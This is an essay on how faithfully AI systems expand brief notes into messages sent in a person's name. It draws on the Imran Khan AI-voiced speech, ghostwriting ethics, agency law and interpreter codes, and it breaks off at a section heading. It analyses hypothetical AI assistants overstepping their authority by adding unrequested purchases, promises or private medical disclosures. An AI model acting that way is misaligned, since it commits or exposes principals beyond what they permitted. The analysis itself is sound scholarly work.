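# Faithfulness when an AI expands a person's brief notes into full speech on their behalf

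## Writing in someone's name from a few notes

Some AI systems turn a person's few words of instruction into a full letter, speech or reply in that person's name, which may go out before the person has read it. The finished text always contains more than the person supplied. This raises the questions of what the system may add and how anyone could tell whether the result still says what the person meant.

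Human helpers faced the same question in December 2023 over a speech by Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan. Khan had been in jail since August, and his party, the Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), could not hold public rallies. It held an online rally instead, which more than 4.5 million people watched, and played four minutes of audio in Khan's voice at the end of the five-hour stream. According to Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023), the party said Khan had sent a "shorthand script" through his lawyers, someone had "fleshed out" the script "into his rhetorical lingo", and a voice-cloning tool from the company ElevenLabs had turned the text into audio. At intervals the party showed the caption "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes".

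According to the reports, AI produced all or most of the voice. Dawn's *PTI blazes a trail with novel use of artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes Azhar Mashwani, who handled social media for Khan, as saying that the start and end were Khan's real voice and that the clone was "a 60 to 65 per cent match".

Reports differ on who wrote the speech. DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* (2023) says the lawyers fleshed out the script, while Dawn's report doesn't say who did. In Reuters' *Pakistan's jailed Imran Khan uses AI-crafted speech to lure votes*, party officials describe a written version that Khan "had approved from prison". Newsday reported that Khan wrote the speech. Jibran Ilyas, the party's head of social media, gave a fuller account in Al Jazeera's *‘Guerilla campaign’* (2024). He said his team explained the idea of an online rally to Khan through the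 lawyers. Khan at first pictured something on Zoom, then gave the go-ahead, and the speech was developed from handwritten notes. In this account Khan approved the event, but Ilyas did not say whether he saw the text. In a post included in Deccan Herald's *Jailed Pak ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI-crafted speech to call for votes*, a supporter of Khan thanked one person for staying up 36 hours to finish the speech, another for translations and a third for getting the notes.

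None of these reports states outright that a language model wrote any of the text. The New York Times' *Imran Khan’s ‘Victory Speech’ From Jail Shows A.I.’s Peril and Promise* (2024) comes closest when it describes the party using AI and "creating the speeches based on notes", but that could just as well describe the audio. Most likely, people wrote the speeches and used AI to voice them.

If Khan approved a finished text, he was using speechwriters in the usual way, except that an AI voice delivered the speech. If he sent notes and other people did the rest, millions heard sentences that he may never have seen. The speech, which the social media team made, opens with a wish to "praise the social media team for this historic attempt". Khan knew about the rally and may well have asked for the compliment, or a member of the team may have added it. Nobody outside can tell without the notes.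 The caption accurately disclosed the AI voice but didn't identify which lines came from Khan.

A second text under Khan's name caused more confusion. *The Economist* published a guest essay by him on 4 January 2024, and four days later reporters at the jail asked whether he had written it. Dawn reported that he replied, "I own the column," and said both that he had given "verbal guidelines" and that he had "verbally dictated" it. Guidelines, unlike dictation, leave the wording to somebody else. The next day Dawn reported Khan as saying that AI had put his dictated points into words, while sources close to him suggested that prison visitors had passed his remarks to someone at the magazine, who assembled them. The party then denied that AI had played any part, according to Asia News Network's *Article published in The Economist authored by Imran, not compiled using AI* (2024). All of these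 accounts come from Khan's side.

### Principal, author and animator

The *principal* is the person in whose name a message goes out and whose position it states. The *notes* are the principal's brief instructions, and the *recipient* is the person or audience that receives the message. The AI turns the notes into a complete message (an *expansion*) and can often consult a *record* of the principal's past messages, calendar and files. Khan was the principal of his speech, his shorthand script was the notes, and his helpers did the work an AI can now do.

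The sociologist Erving Goffman used "principal" in nearly this sense. In *Forms of Talk* (1981), he argued that the everyday word "speaker" combines three roles. The *animator* is "the talking machine", the body that produces the sound. The *author* has chosen the words. The *principal* is "someone who is committed to what the words say". In ordinary conversation one person fills all three roles. Goffman's example of a split is the simultaneous translation of a political speech, where the interpreter voices the words, a speechwriter may have composed the original, and the politician is committed to what it says.

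When an AI expands notes, it takes over most of the authorship, and it is also the animator if it sends the message or reads it aloud. It does not become the principal, whom Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, describes as "the party who is socially responsible for what is said". For example, a recipient who accepts an invitation accepts it from the person whose name is on it.

Two details in Goffman's account make the AI's job harder. His author selects "the sentiments that are being expressed" as well as the words, so the AI supplies some of the meaning too. An AI told to "thank her" that writes "I don't know how I would have managed without you" has chosen a feeling, and quite a strong one. Goffman also says that a principal speaks in a particular capacity, which can change in the middle of a meeting. A woman might write to the same neighbour as a friend or as treasurer of the residents'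 association, and the AI can rarely tell which from five words of notes.

Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020) named the wider field in *AI-Mediated Communication*. They define the term as communication between people in which a computational agent works on a communicator's behalf "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages". This covers both spelling correction and a machine that conducts a whole correspondence, but not a voice assistant that answers its owner's questions, because the assistant represents nobody. The paper proposes several dimensions for classifying such systems. The two most relevant here are magnitude, or how much the AI changes, and autonomy, or how far it can act without the sender's supervision. Gmail's suggested replies are modest on both, since they are only a few words long and the user picks one or ignores them all. Expanding someone's notes without their review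 is near the high end of both.

Hancock and colleagues compare the arrangement to the principal–agent relationship in economics, where the principal is the person who delegates authority. Usually that person is also the principal in Goffman's sense, the one committed to what the words say. But when a secretary has an AI write in the director's name, the director is the principal in Goffman's sense, even though the secretary typed the instructions.

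### Five kinds of addition

An *addition* is anything in the message that the notes do not state. Suppose someone texts an assistant: "tell Ruth no to the panel, too much on, maybe next yr". The reply to Ruth might contain any of the following additions.

| Kind of addition | What it adds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | Phrasing and layout that make no new claim | "Dear Ruth, I won't be able to join the panel." |
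| Fact | A claim about how things are | "I have two reports due that month." |
| Stance or feeling | A position, including how strongly the principal holds it, or an emotion | "I think the panel is an excellent idea." |
| Commitment | A promise, offer, acceptance or admission that Ruth may hold the principal to | "I will do it next year." |
| Disclosure | Information about the principal that Ruth did not have | "My treatment runs until May." |

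These kinds overlap. The line about treatment, which the AI found in the calendar, is both a fact and a disclosure. Being true doesn't justify including it, because the principal also knew about the treatment and chose to write "too much on". Commitments are the easiest to create by accident. An AI trying to sound friendly can turn "Maybe next yr" into "I'd be happy to do it next year", and Ruth may then keep a seat free.

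An AI cannot avoid the problem by adding nothing. If it forwarded the notes unchanged, Ruth would receive an instruction about herself in the third person, because the principal addressed the notes to the assistant. Any fix adds at least some wording. The notes are twelve words long, so at least sixty-eight words of a polite eighty-word reply must come from the record, from convention, or from a guess.

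The language forces some of these choices. Goffman mentions that many languages make a speaker choose among second-person pronouns, and that the choice helps settle who the parties are to each other. An AI replying to Ruth in French must write *tu* or *vous*, and either one implies something about the relationship that the notes don't specify. Keeping the message short doesn't prevent unintended implications. "No, I can't do the panel" adds almost no content, but Ruth could easily read irritation into it that the principal never felt.

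Leaving things out is also a risk. If the AI drops "maybe next yr" because it is vague, Ruth loses the one friendly signal in the notes. *Faithfulness* therefore requires the message to say what the principal meant, leave out nothing they needed said, and add nothing they would disown.

### When the principal cannot review the message

Normally a draft goes back to the person who asked for it, and that person catches mistakes that nobody else could. For example, they know that the reports are finished or that Ruth assigned them, even if neither fact is in the notes or the record.

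The principal also loses the chance to *approve* the text, which means reading it and accepting it as their own before it goes out. Ghostwriting is usually justified by this approval. It also keeps responsibility simple, because once the principal has approved the letter, it hardly matters who wrote which sentence. Without approval, Ruth can fairly say that she had a promise in writing, even if the principal is also right to answer that the assistant made it up.

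The early evidence on whom recipients blame is mixed. Hancock and colleagues cite research in which readers still held the writer, not the spellchecker, responsible for spelling errors. They also cite Hohenstein and Jung's experiment on suggested replies, in which people whose conversations went badly assigned significantly less responsibility to their partner when AI had been involved. Both findings concern small interventions, so they are weak evidence of how people would treat a letter written entirely by an AI. Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020) poses the open question: "will the responsible author be the human or the AI?" In the same article, Hancock also worried that an assistant belonging to a large company might serve interests that conflict with the user's. A principal who reads the draft might notice an addition that suits the vendor.

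How much the principal loses by not reading the draft depends on why they don't read it. Sometimes they can't be reached before a deadline, because they are in surgery or in a cell with no visitors. The AI then has to settle its doubts alone. It can send the full message, send a more cautious one, or send nothing, which can also harm the principal if an offer lapses before anyone answers it.

More often the principal *could be asked, but not easily*. They may be asleep or in a meeting, and every question uses up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save. If Reuters' version is right, Khan was in this position, since the lawyers could slowly carry a draft in and an answer out. The AI then has to judge which doubts are worth an interruption. It should probably ask before making a promise that wasn't in the notes, but it probably doesn't need to ask whether to open with "Dear" or "Hi".

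In other cases the principal *will see the message only later*, perhaps in the sent folder that evening. They can still correct it, apologise for it or adopt it, as Khan adopted the *Economist* essay four days after it appeared. But a correction may come too late if Ruth has already given the seat away. Later adoption is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than prior approval, because a principal may let a slightly wrong message stand to avoid the embarrassment of disowning something people have already read.

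In 2020, Hancock and colleagues described unsupervised messaging mostly as a future possibility, with automated birthday wishes and scheduling as their examples. By late 2026 it was a consumer product. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in September. According to Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, it can draft and send email "once authorized", and has a separate agent called Sentinel to help stop it doing things online that the user has not approved. Bell (2026), in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*, reported that since November it can also phone businesses to book appointments and tables for paying users. On a live call, the user has no practical way to approve each sentence in advance.

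OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, arrived at the end of September. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) reports that the company calls a Dot "an extension of you" and says it connects to more than 4,000 apps. Dots still seek approval in some cases. One early tester's Dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it only after the tester agreed. But the notes are getting shorter. Users have been able to instruct a Dot by text message since late October (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent*).

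The controls on such products mostly govern actions. According to OpenAI's help pages, app permissions determine when ChatGPT may read a connected account or act in it for the user. OpenAI also lets ChatGPT send email "from or on behalf of" some shared and delegated mailboxes. A user who turns on sending without confirmation has decided that a reply to Ruth may go out. Unless the user also cuts off access to the calendar, they have not decided whether the reply may mention the treatment.

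## What ghostwriters may add, and why the client's approval matters

Litigants in ancient Athens paid speechwriters to turn their wishes into finished speeches. In 1991 the communication scholar Lois Einhorn wrote that someone else had written "almost every statement spoken by major political, business, and academic leaders". Scholars have argued for decades over whether ghostwriting is honest. The usual defence depends heavily on the client's approval, which an unreviewed AI message lacks.

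### The dispute over ghostwritten speeches

Ernest Bormann, a scholar of speech, made the best-known case against ghostwriting in 1961. *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession* (Świątczak-Wasilewska, 2024) summarises it as the claim that ghostwriting is "unethical and deceitful" because it misleads the audience about the speaker. Listeners use a speech to judge the person giving it, so a well-argued, well-informed speech suggests that the speaker can argue and has studied the subject. If a ghostwriter supplied the arguments and research, listeners get a false impression even when every sentence is true and the speaker agrees with all of it. Bormann concluded that nobody should take such speeches as representing the speaker's "honest, independent ability and achievement".

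How much this matters depends on why the recipient is reading. Ruth only needs to know whether she has a panellist, so she loses nothing if an AI tidied the grammar. An employer reading a cover letter is partly testing whether the applicant can write one. A friend reading an apology wants evidence that the writer has thought about what they did. An AI could misrepresent the principal in the cover letter or the apology even if it added no false statements.

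Franklyn Haiman reopened the argument in his 1984 essay "Ghostwriting and the Cult of Leadership", and both Bormann and J. Jeffery Auer published responses. Matthew Seeger answered the critics the following year in an article meant to exorcise "the great man spirit" from the debate. He traced Bormann's objection to ideas about character and the perfect orator in Aristotle, Cato and Quintilian. A modern chief executive is not an orator of that kind, and defenders of speechwriting see the speech as one more thing an organisation produces together.

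Seeger later listed three assumptions behind executive ghostwriting: executives are too busy to write, a ghostwriter is much like an accountant or engineer, and the audience somehow knows that the speaker had help. In a 1981 literature review, Einhorn gave similar practical reasons, including lack of time, lack of energy, and the demands of the mass media.

A busy client has good reason to let someone else draft a speech, but should still read it. The accountant comparison is also imperfect, because a tax return isn't a first-person account of what the client thinks and feels. The assumption that audiences know about ghostwriting and don't mind is plausible for presidents, but much less so for a neighbour opening an email. Jerry Tarver, who wrote about speechwriting in the 1980s, pointed out that most speeches would suffer badly if the speaker closed by thanking the speechwriter. If audiences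 knew and didn't mind, the thanks would do no harm. Voters in particular seem to care about the person behind the words. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites research from 2021 in which citizens valued authenticity in politicians more than competence and even integrity.

In *Ghostwriting and the Ethics of Authenticity*, Knapp and Hulbert (2016) take a case-by-case approach, asking when a leader may claim a ghostwriter's words, when doing so becomes dangerously misleading, and what happens to public trust once people know about the practice. They keep the useful part of Bormann's objection, the concern about a false impression of someone's "knowledge, competence, or qualifications", without condemning every speech with a second author.

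### How speechwriters learn what a client would say

A good ghostwriter researches the client thoroughly. Bruss (2011), in *Ghosting Authenticity*, interviewed Alan Perlman, a linguist who wrote speeches for executives at General Motors and Kraft Foods in the 1980s and 1990s. Perlman profiles each client at three levels: verbal style (vocabulary and sentence patterns), "rhetorical techniques" (preferred ways of making a point, such as jokes, statistics or historical stories), and "intellectual character" (what the client knows, including anything outside business).

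Perlman also talks to clients, which matters at least as much. For a speech on innovation, he met with the Kraft executive Robert McVicker and two of McVicker's staff. McVicker decided to argue that progress requires innovation, and he supplied many of the examples. Perlman read about the subject and added a passage on the Manhattan Project. Years later, Perlman could still go through the printed speech paragraph by paragraph and say which ideas were McVicker's and which were his own.

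Samuel Rosenman, who led Franklin Roosevelt's speechwriters, said important addresses took up to ten days and often needed twelve or thirteen drafts. According to American Heritage's *Ghosts In The White House*, Rosenman emphasised that Roosevelt always did the final polishing. His writers came to know his habits of expression so well that they could almost follow his thinking, but Roosevelt also corrected them through successive drafts.

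Not all speechwriters have this kind of access. Świątczak-Wasilewska cites research finding that White House speechwriters since Lyndon Johnson's presidency have often had weak connections to the president and known too little about policy to write accurately about it. A few weeks into his job at General Motors, Perlman had to write a speech for the chief executive, Roger Smith. He asked his boss what Smith should say, and his boss suggested giving Smith a first draft. An AI with five words of notes has similarly little to work from, but its first draft may be delivered without revision.

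### Ethopoeia and the client's voice

The ancient Greeks called this craft *ethopoeia*, or "character-making". It meant portraying a speaker's character through the words written for them. Students practised by composing what a general might say to his soldiers in danger, or a man to his wife before a journey. The critic Dionysius of Halicarnassus admired the speechwriter Lysias for it, and said none of the people in his speeches lacked character or vitality.

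A ghostwriter reproduces the client's voice selectively. Duffy and Winchell, whom Bruss quotes, wrote in 1989 that the process is "not imitative, it is representational", meaning that the writer looks for a voice that "captures the essence of the person and creates the image the speaker intends". An exact imitation would keep the client's false starts and convoluted sentences, which few clients want. One of Perlman's clients complained that a speech didn't sound like him. Perlman was sure he had the style exactly right, but the client wanted to sound like "a computer guy", not a German-born academic speaking his second language.

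An AI with access to thousands of its principal's sent emails can study how the principal writes, and may imitate it well. But it can't learn from them how the principal wants to come across in a particular letter unless the principal has said so somewhere. Perlman learned what his client wanted because the client read the draft and objected.

A weakness of ethopoeia that matters more for faithfulness is that it aims at plausibility. Dionysius reports that when the facts of a client's life didn't help, Lysias invented a suitable moral tone. Perlman was similarly relaxed about having an executive say he recalled reading a speech by Winston Churchill, whether or not he had read it, as long as he plausibly could have. In the terms used above, that is an added fact, and it may be false. Perlman also said that a defence of the humanities he wrote for Smith was really "my speech", one of the perhaps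 five to ten per cent of his speeches that were truly his. He made it believable by having Smith admit he had no first-hand experience of the subject.

A convincing voice is therefore weak evidence that the content is right, and it can even hide mistakes. The wife of one of Perlman's clients could hardly believe that her husband hadn't written his speech himself. If she couldn't tell, a stranger is unlikely to notice that a phrase or a promise came from somebody else.

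### What speechwriters say they owe the speaker

Świątczak-Wasilewska surveyed twenty speechwriters, most of whom worked for governments and the rest mainly in business. Most rejected Bormann's argument, and some called it "ridiculous" or "stupid". They assume that the speaker owns the speech, that speaker and writer collaborate, that the writer only helps the speaker reach the speaker's own goals, and that the writer should give "as good an account of the speaker as possible". A speechwriter for a Swedish prime minister described hours of dialogue and said that if a draft was wrong, "he will tell me". Another, who worked for the vice-chancellor of Cambridge, said no speaker should deliver a speech they don't entirely endorse.

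The researcher found this small group through speechwriters' conferences, and they were defending their own profession, so their answers probably describe the job at its best. Their concessions are more informative. Several said that ethical problems arise when speaker and writer collaborate too little, or when lobbyists or sponsors write the speech. A writer for the Danish government doubted that a speech could be authentic unless the writer worked directly with the speaker. So people who find Bormann's objection silly would still have reason to worry about an AI that works from a text message and never hears back from the sender.

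Ghostwriters also expect to keep their own opinions out. One American writer, an atheist, had a speaker invoke God at the end of a speech and was comfortable with it, because the job was to help the speaker find their thoughts and voice. An AI should likewise keep out its own habits, such as ending letters on a hopeful note, when the principal doesn't share them.

### Testing the defence without a review

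These accounts rely on five conditions for legitimate ghostwriting: the ideas are the client's, and the client takes part in the writing, approves the text, delivers it, and answers for it in public. An AI that works from notes and sends the message without the client reading it can meet some of them.

An AI can keep at least partly to the principal's ideas. In the notes "No to the panel" and "too much on", both the decision and the reason are the principal's. The AI meets this condition to the extent that it adds only what the principal has said or clearly implied, and it has more control over this condition than over the others.

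The client contributes only twelve words to Ruth's letter. A long record of past instructions and corrections partly makes up for this, much as Roosevelt's writers learned from years of his edits, but it doesn't replace being able to ask the client questions. The Professional Speechwriters Association wrote in its code of ethics that speechwriters are willing to speak "truth to power", which requires someone to listen and reply.

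The client no longer approves the text at all. Permission in advance and adoption afterwards can both have legal effects, but neither involves the client reading the words before Ruth does. When a Berlin newspaper printed an article under Calvin Coolidge's name, he told reporters that he "never wrote any such article and never authorized it" (*Excerpts of the President's News Conference*). Authorising the article could have made it his even though he hadn't written it.

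The client also no longer delivers the speech, which removes a safeguard. Someone who reads a speech aloud at least meets every sentence, even if they skipped the drafts, and can stop, skip a line or disown it on the spot. Ad-libbing is therefore the client's last chance to correct the text. In one old story, President Warren Harding stumbled over a passage in the middle of a speech, told the audience he had never seen it before, and added that he didn't believe what he had just read. The story is hard to trace and may be embellished, but a speaker could do this. Roosevelt's writers feared his improvisations enough to form a mock "Society for Prevention of Ad-Libbing". According to ProRhetoric's *From “Oratorical Inflation” … to Rhetorical Recession?*, speechwriters still mostly prefer speakers who read the text as written.

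Harding's speeches also show that a familiar voice is weak evidence of who wrote the words. Phelps and Pace's *Judson Churchill Welliver, Wordsmith* describes his reliance on Judson Welliver, the first full-time presidential speechwriter, whose official title was "literary clerk". American Heritage nevertheless called Harding's speeches "unmistakably his own", based on a florid 1920 address calling for "not nostrums but normalcy". Harding may well have written that address, since it came before Welliver's White House job. But Welliver later wrote speeches to sound like Harding, so listeners could not have told from the sound alone which man had written them.

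A newspaper article offers no such safeguard. The media blogger Dan Kennedy complained that the *Boston Globe* had not done enough to make sure that four Democratic candidates for the US Senate wrote their own op-eds. In ProRhetoric's *Is there an ethical distinction between ghostwriting and speechwriting?*, he argues that having to speak the words "changes the equation", whereas a candidate might never see a ghostwritten op-ed. A commenter on his blog mocked him for being shocked, since staff write signed articles for elected officials all the time. The commenter is right about who writes them, but that doesn't answer Kennedy's point, because a reader can know that an aide wrote the piece and still assume that the candidate read it.

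An unreviewed AI message is much closer to the op-ed than to a speech the client delivers, even when software reads it aloud. Imran Khan's cloned voice made his online speech sound as though he were delivering it, but Khan never had to say the words himself.

The client is still publicly responsible for what is said on their behalf, but this is harder to justify when they had no chance to cross out a promise. Even when the client reviews the text, blame and praise may be uneven. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) discusses an argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that someone who writes with AI can be blamed if things go wrong but doesn't earn equal praise if they go well.

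### The stricter rule in medical journals

Some fields don't leave approval to custom. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes widely used rules on who may put their name on a research paper. According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet four criteria:

- contribute substantially to the design of the work, or to its data
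- draft the paper or review it critically for important intellectual content
- give final approval of the version to be published
- agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

A person who sent notes and never saw the paper would fail the second and third criteria. The AI would fail the fourth, because a chatbot can't be accountable, and ICMJE bars journals and authors from listing one as an author. An unreviewed expansion therefore has no author under these rules. The committee also tells authors to review and edit AI output carefully, because it can sound authoritative while being wrong, incomplete or biased. ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January.

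A message declining a panel invitation doesn't need to meet the ICMJE's four authorship criteria. Medical research is different because readers rely on the named authors to have checked the claims, and because authorship also earns people jobs and grants. But the ICMJE rules require authors both to approve a text and to be answerable for it, two things that speechwriters tend to treat as one. A similar standard makes sense for some messages an AI might write in a person's name, such as a witness statement or a reference for a former employee, where the recipient is relying on that person to have checked every line.

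### Whose text people think it is

Users are often willing to sign AI text that they don't feel is theirs. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments run in 2022. In the first, 30 people produced four postcards about an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, made one by editing up to 30 words of a draft by GPT-3 (an early language model), chose one from three drafts, and were given one without any say in the text. They posted each card online and filled in the author's name. Participants felt that the AI-written cards belonged to the AI far more than the ones they had written did. Yet only seven of the 30 named AI as an author of the card they were given. Training the model on a participant's own writing made no detectable difference to their sense of ownership, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

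In the second experiment, 96 people received cards that supposedly came from either an AI or a human ghostwriter called Sasha. This time they picked the authors from a list. For the AI card, 71 credited the AI, and for Sasha's card, 79 credited a human ghostwriter. People credited the AI much more often than in the first experiment, probably in large part because the list reminded them that they could. Since the way people give credit changes this much with the design of a form, it is weak evidence of what they think authorship requires.

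Participants in both experiments saw each card before they posted it. One of them justified not labelling AI text on the condition that the user "reviews the text before it is sent". Neither experiment covered messages sent without review, which the person in effect signs unseen.

More recent work suggests that brief notes make this detachment worse. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the resulting stories. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) reviews other studies in which more substantial or detailed input had the same effect. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) suggests that professional writers protect their sense of ownership by controlling revision. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) cites a study in which people felt more ownership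 of AI-written technical content, including emails, than of poems. Someone may readily call a two-line scheduling email theirs but hesitate to say the same of a eulogy.

Feeling that a text is yours doesn't make it accurate, though, and review catches less than its defenders assume. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions, then edited AI versions until the text reflected their views. People changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, usually very slightly, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better. But readers who saw both versions, without knowing which was which, thought the AI-assisted writers held more extreme opinions, a change that most writers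 had said they didn't want. In a follow-up, warning people about such distortions had no reliable effect on how often they edited.

These writers had just written down their own views, so they had an unusually good basis for comparison, yet they still failed to catch the shift. They would probably have been better at spotting an invented promise or a wrong date, but the experiment didn't test this.

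This weakens the case for approval as a check on tone more than as a way of taking responsibility, because a person who reads a letter and lets it be sent has had the chance to refuse it. Perlman could be bold with his Churchill quotations because a client would see them and could strike them out. When an AI writes straight to Ruth, the principal has no chance to do this, so the AI should guess freely about phrasing but be much more reluctant to guess about what the principal has read, feels or will do next year.

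## Finding the limits of what the AI is authorized to say

A principal may have permitted a message beforehand without ever reading it. The AI's *authority* is whatever the principal has permitted it to say or do, expressly or by reasonable implication. Implied permission is harder to determine, and courts have had the same difficulty with human agents for centuries. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarised the US rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Courts often follow the Restatement, though it isn't legislation, and its categories are useful even for messages that would never lead to a lawsuit.

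### When a message binds the principal

Suppose Sam emails a woman and offers to sell her a used van for $6,000. She texts her assistant, "yes to Sam's van, collect thurs", and the assistant sends this:

> Hi Sam, yes, I'll take the van for $6,000. I can collect it on Thursday at ten. I'll have the roof rack too, for the $200 you mentioned.

If the assistant were human, it would have *express* authority to accept the van and to suggest Thursday, because she put both in words.

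The price and the time fall under *implied* authority. Her notes mention neither, but she can't buy the van without paying for it, and Sam has named only one price. The Restatement groups express and implied authority together as "actual authority", which extends to acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. If her calendar shows a dental appointment at ten on Thursday, an assistant that can see it couldn't reasonably think she wanted to collect the van then. The official commentary adds that if an act would have serious consequences for the principal, that can be a reason to doubt she permitted it, even when her instructions left room for discretion.

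The assistant had no actual authority to buy the roof rack. She may well want one, but nothing she told the assistant suggests it. She might still have to pay for it because of *apparent* authority, which protects Sam. This exists when the other party reasonably believes the agent has authority, based on something the principal said or did. If she had told Sam last week, "My assistant handles my purchases, so sort out the details there," Sam could probably hold her to the roof rack. A private instruction to the assistant not to buy extras wouldn't help her, since Sam never saw it. But an agent can't create apparent authority alone, so she wouldn't owe the $200 if Sam had relied only on the assistant's assurance.

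*Ratification* comes afterwards. If she reads the sent message on Wednesday, then turns up, takes the roof rack and pays $6,200, her conduct ratifies the purchase, and the law treats it as authorised from the start. She has to know the material facts, so glancing at the first line generally isn't enough. She can't ratify only part of the deal, such as by keeping the roof rack but rejecting its price. She can also be too late, for example if Sam has already withdrawn. Imran Khan informally ratified the *Economist* essay when he told reporters "I own the column", and how much weight his statement deserves depends on whether he knew what the essay said.

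The woman can therefore owe Sam $200 for something she never asked for. Apparent authority determines who bears the loss when an agent oversteps, not whether the message was faithful. Actual authority is a better guide to faithfulness because it depends on what she conveyed and what a careful helper would understand from it.

### When the agent is software

All of this assumes a human assistant. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Restatement's definition of agency, in which one person agrees that "another person" will act for them and that other person consents. Software is not a legal person and can't consent in this sense. The Restatement's commentary, which predates language models, calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and treats a malfunctioning program like any other malfunctioning tool.

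Treating the AI literally as a tool makes the buyer worse off. She could argue that a human assistant had no authority to buy a roof rack, but that argument is weaker for a tool, because a tool has no authority to exceed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, also treats software as a tool. It allows two parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if nobody on either side reviewed what they did. The drafters assumed that these programs would stay within their preset programming, but they foresaw that autonomous ones might arrive and left the courts to adapt the law.

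It is also unclear whose belief counts when the agent is an AI, since actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed the principal wanted. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that software made at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer knew, since a deterministic program does only what its programmer wrote. That approach doesn't work for a language model, because nobody who trained it had any view about Sam's roof rack. A court could instead ask what a reasonable person with the same notes and record would have inferred. That would be close to the test for human agents, but it isn't settled law.

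A human who oversteps can owe compensation too. Under the Restatement, someone who claims to act for another person implicitly promises that they have the authority, and the other side can sue if they don't. An AI has no money to pay Sam. Whether Sam could claim against the company that supplied the AI is unsettled and probably depends on the terms of service and consumer law.

Apparent authority also assumes that the recipient knows an agent is involved. If the email comes from the woman's own address and is signed with her name, Sam thinks she wrote it. A court would probably still hold her to it, since she gave the software her account, but it would be deciding whose message it was and might never consider whether the software had authority. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that agency law is useful for identifying problems with AI agents, including how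 much discretion they have and whom they are loyal to. Kolt is less optimistic about the usual remedies, such as monitoring and incentives, when an agent works very fast and its decisions are hard to interpret.

### Interpreters and spokespeople

Agency law covers many occupations, from estate agents to ship captains. Two occupations are closer to the AI's job because they consist of speaking for someone else, and they have very different rules about adding to what that person has said.

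Interpreters are supposed to add nothing. The US National Council on Interpreting in Health Care tells medical interpreters to render messages completely, "without adding, omitting, or substituting". Court interpreters have a stricter code, from the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators, which rules out explanation and paraphrase and requires them to convey even hedges, false starts and repetitions. Rendering "I think it was blue, maybe" as "It was blue" would mislead a jury deciding whether to trust the witness.

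What interpreters actually do is messier. For *Interpreting as Interaction* (1998), the linguist Cecilia Wadensjö recorded interpreters working between Swedish and Russian speakers, in settings such as clinics and immigration interviews, and compared what they said with the originals. Her main types are:

- a *close* rendition, with roughly the same content and style as the original
- an *expanded* rendition, which makes more explicit than the speaker did
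- a *reduced* rendition, which makes less explicit
- a *substituting* rendition, which adds some things and loses others
- a *summarized* rendition, which covers several utterances at once
- a *non-rendition*, which has no original behind it, such as the interpreter's own request for clarification
- a *zero* rendition, where the interpreter leaves something untranslated.

These types fit the reply to Ruth quite well. The notes were "tell Ruth no to the panel, too much on, maybe next yr". "I won't be able to join the panel" is a close rendition. "I have two reports due that month" is an expanded one, because it spells out a reason the principal left vague. "I think the panel is an excellent idea" is a non-rendition. "I will do it next year" is a substitution, because it replaces "maybe" with a promise. The substitution is probably the hardest to catch, because a checker who looks for its source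 in the notes will find one.

The interpreter's rule can't apply to the whole letter, though, because even "Dear Ruth" would break it. Interpreters can also speak for themselves. In court, they do this by switching to the third person, as in "the interpreter asks the witness to repeat the answer". An AI writing as "I" in the principal's name has no such way to express its own doubts.

Spokespeople have more freedom. In *Proxy Assertion* (2020), the philosopher Kirk Ludwig explains that people accept what a press secretary says in that role as committing the president, much as if the president had said it. The press secretary isn't making a personal assertion and doesn't have to believe what they announce. This leaves them room to choose the words, provided the president has already settled the position. If the president hasn't decided on a tax cut, a press secretary who announces one isn't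 stating the president's view, however well they match the president's style.

Ludwig's account relies on everyone accepting the role. Reporters know who the press secretary is, and the president can say later that the press secretary misspoke. Ruth doesn't know she is hearing from a proxy, so she will take an unlabelled letter as the principal's own assertion. This is a reason to give the AI somewhat less latitude than a press secretary has.

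The AI can still choose wording much as a spokesperson would. It can also supply facts to some extent. A press secretary may use the facts in a briefing book, but the AI shouldn't treat the principal's calendar the same way, because the principal didn't compile it for Ruth. For stances, the AI should follow the interpreter's rule and preserve the principal's hedges, so if the principal is lukewarm about the panel, the letter should be too.

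A lawyer negotiating a settlement is a better comparison for commitments. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the client decides whether to settle, however much of the drafting and bargaining the lawyer does. Disclosures are simpler, since interpreters have duties of confidentiality and press secretaries routinely know more than they may say. Neither would mention the medical treatment in the calendar unless the principal had asked them to.

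### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

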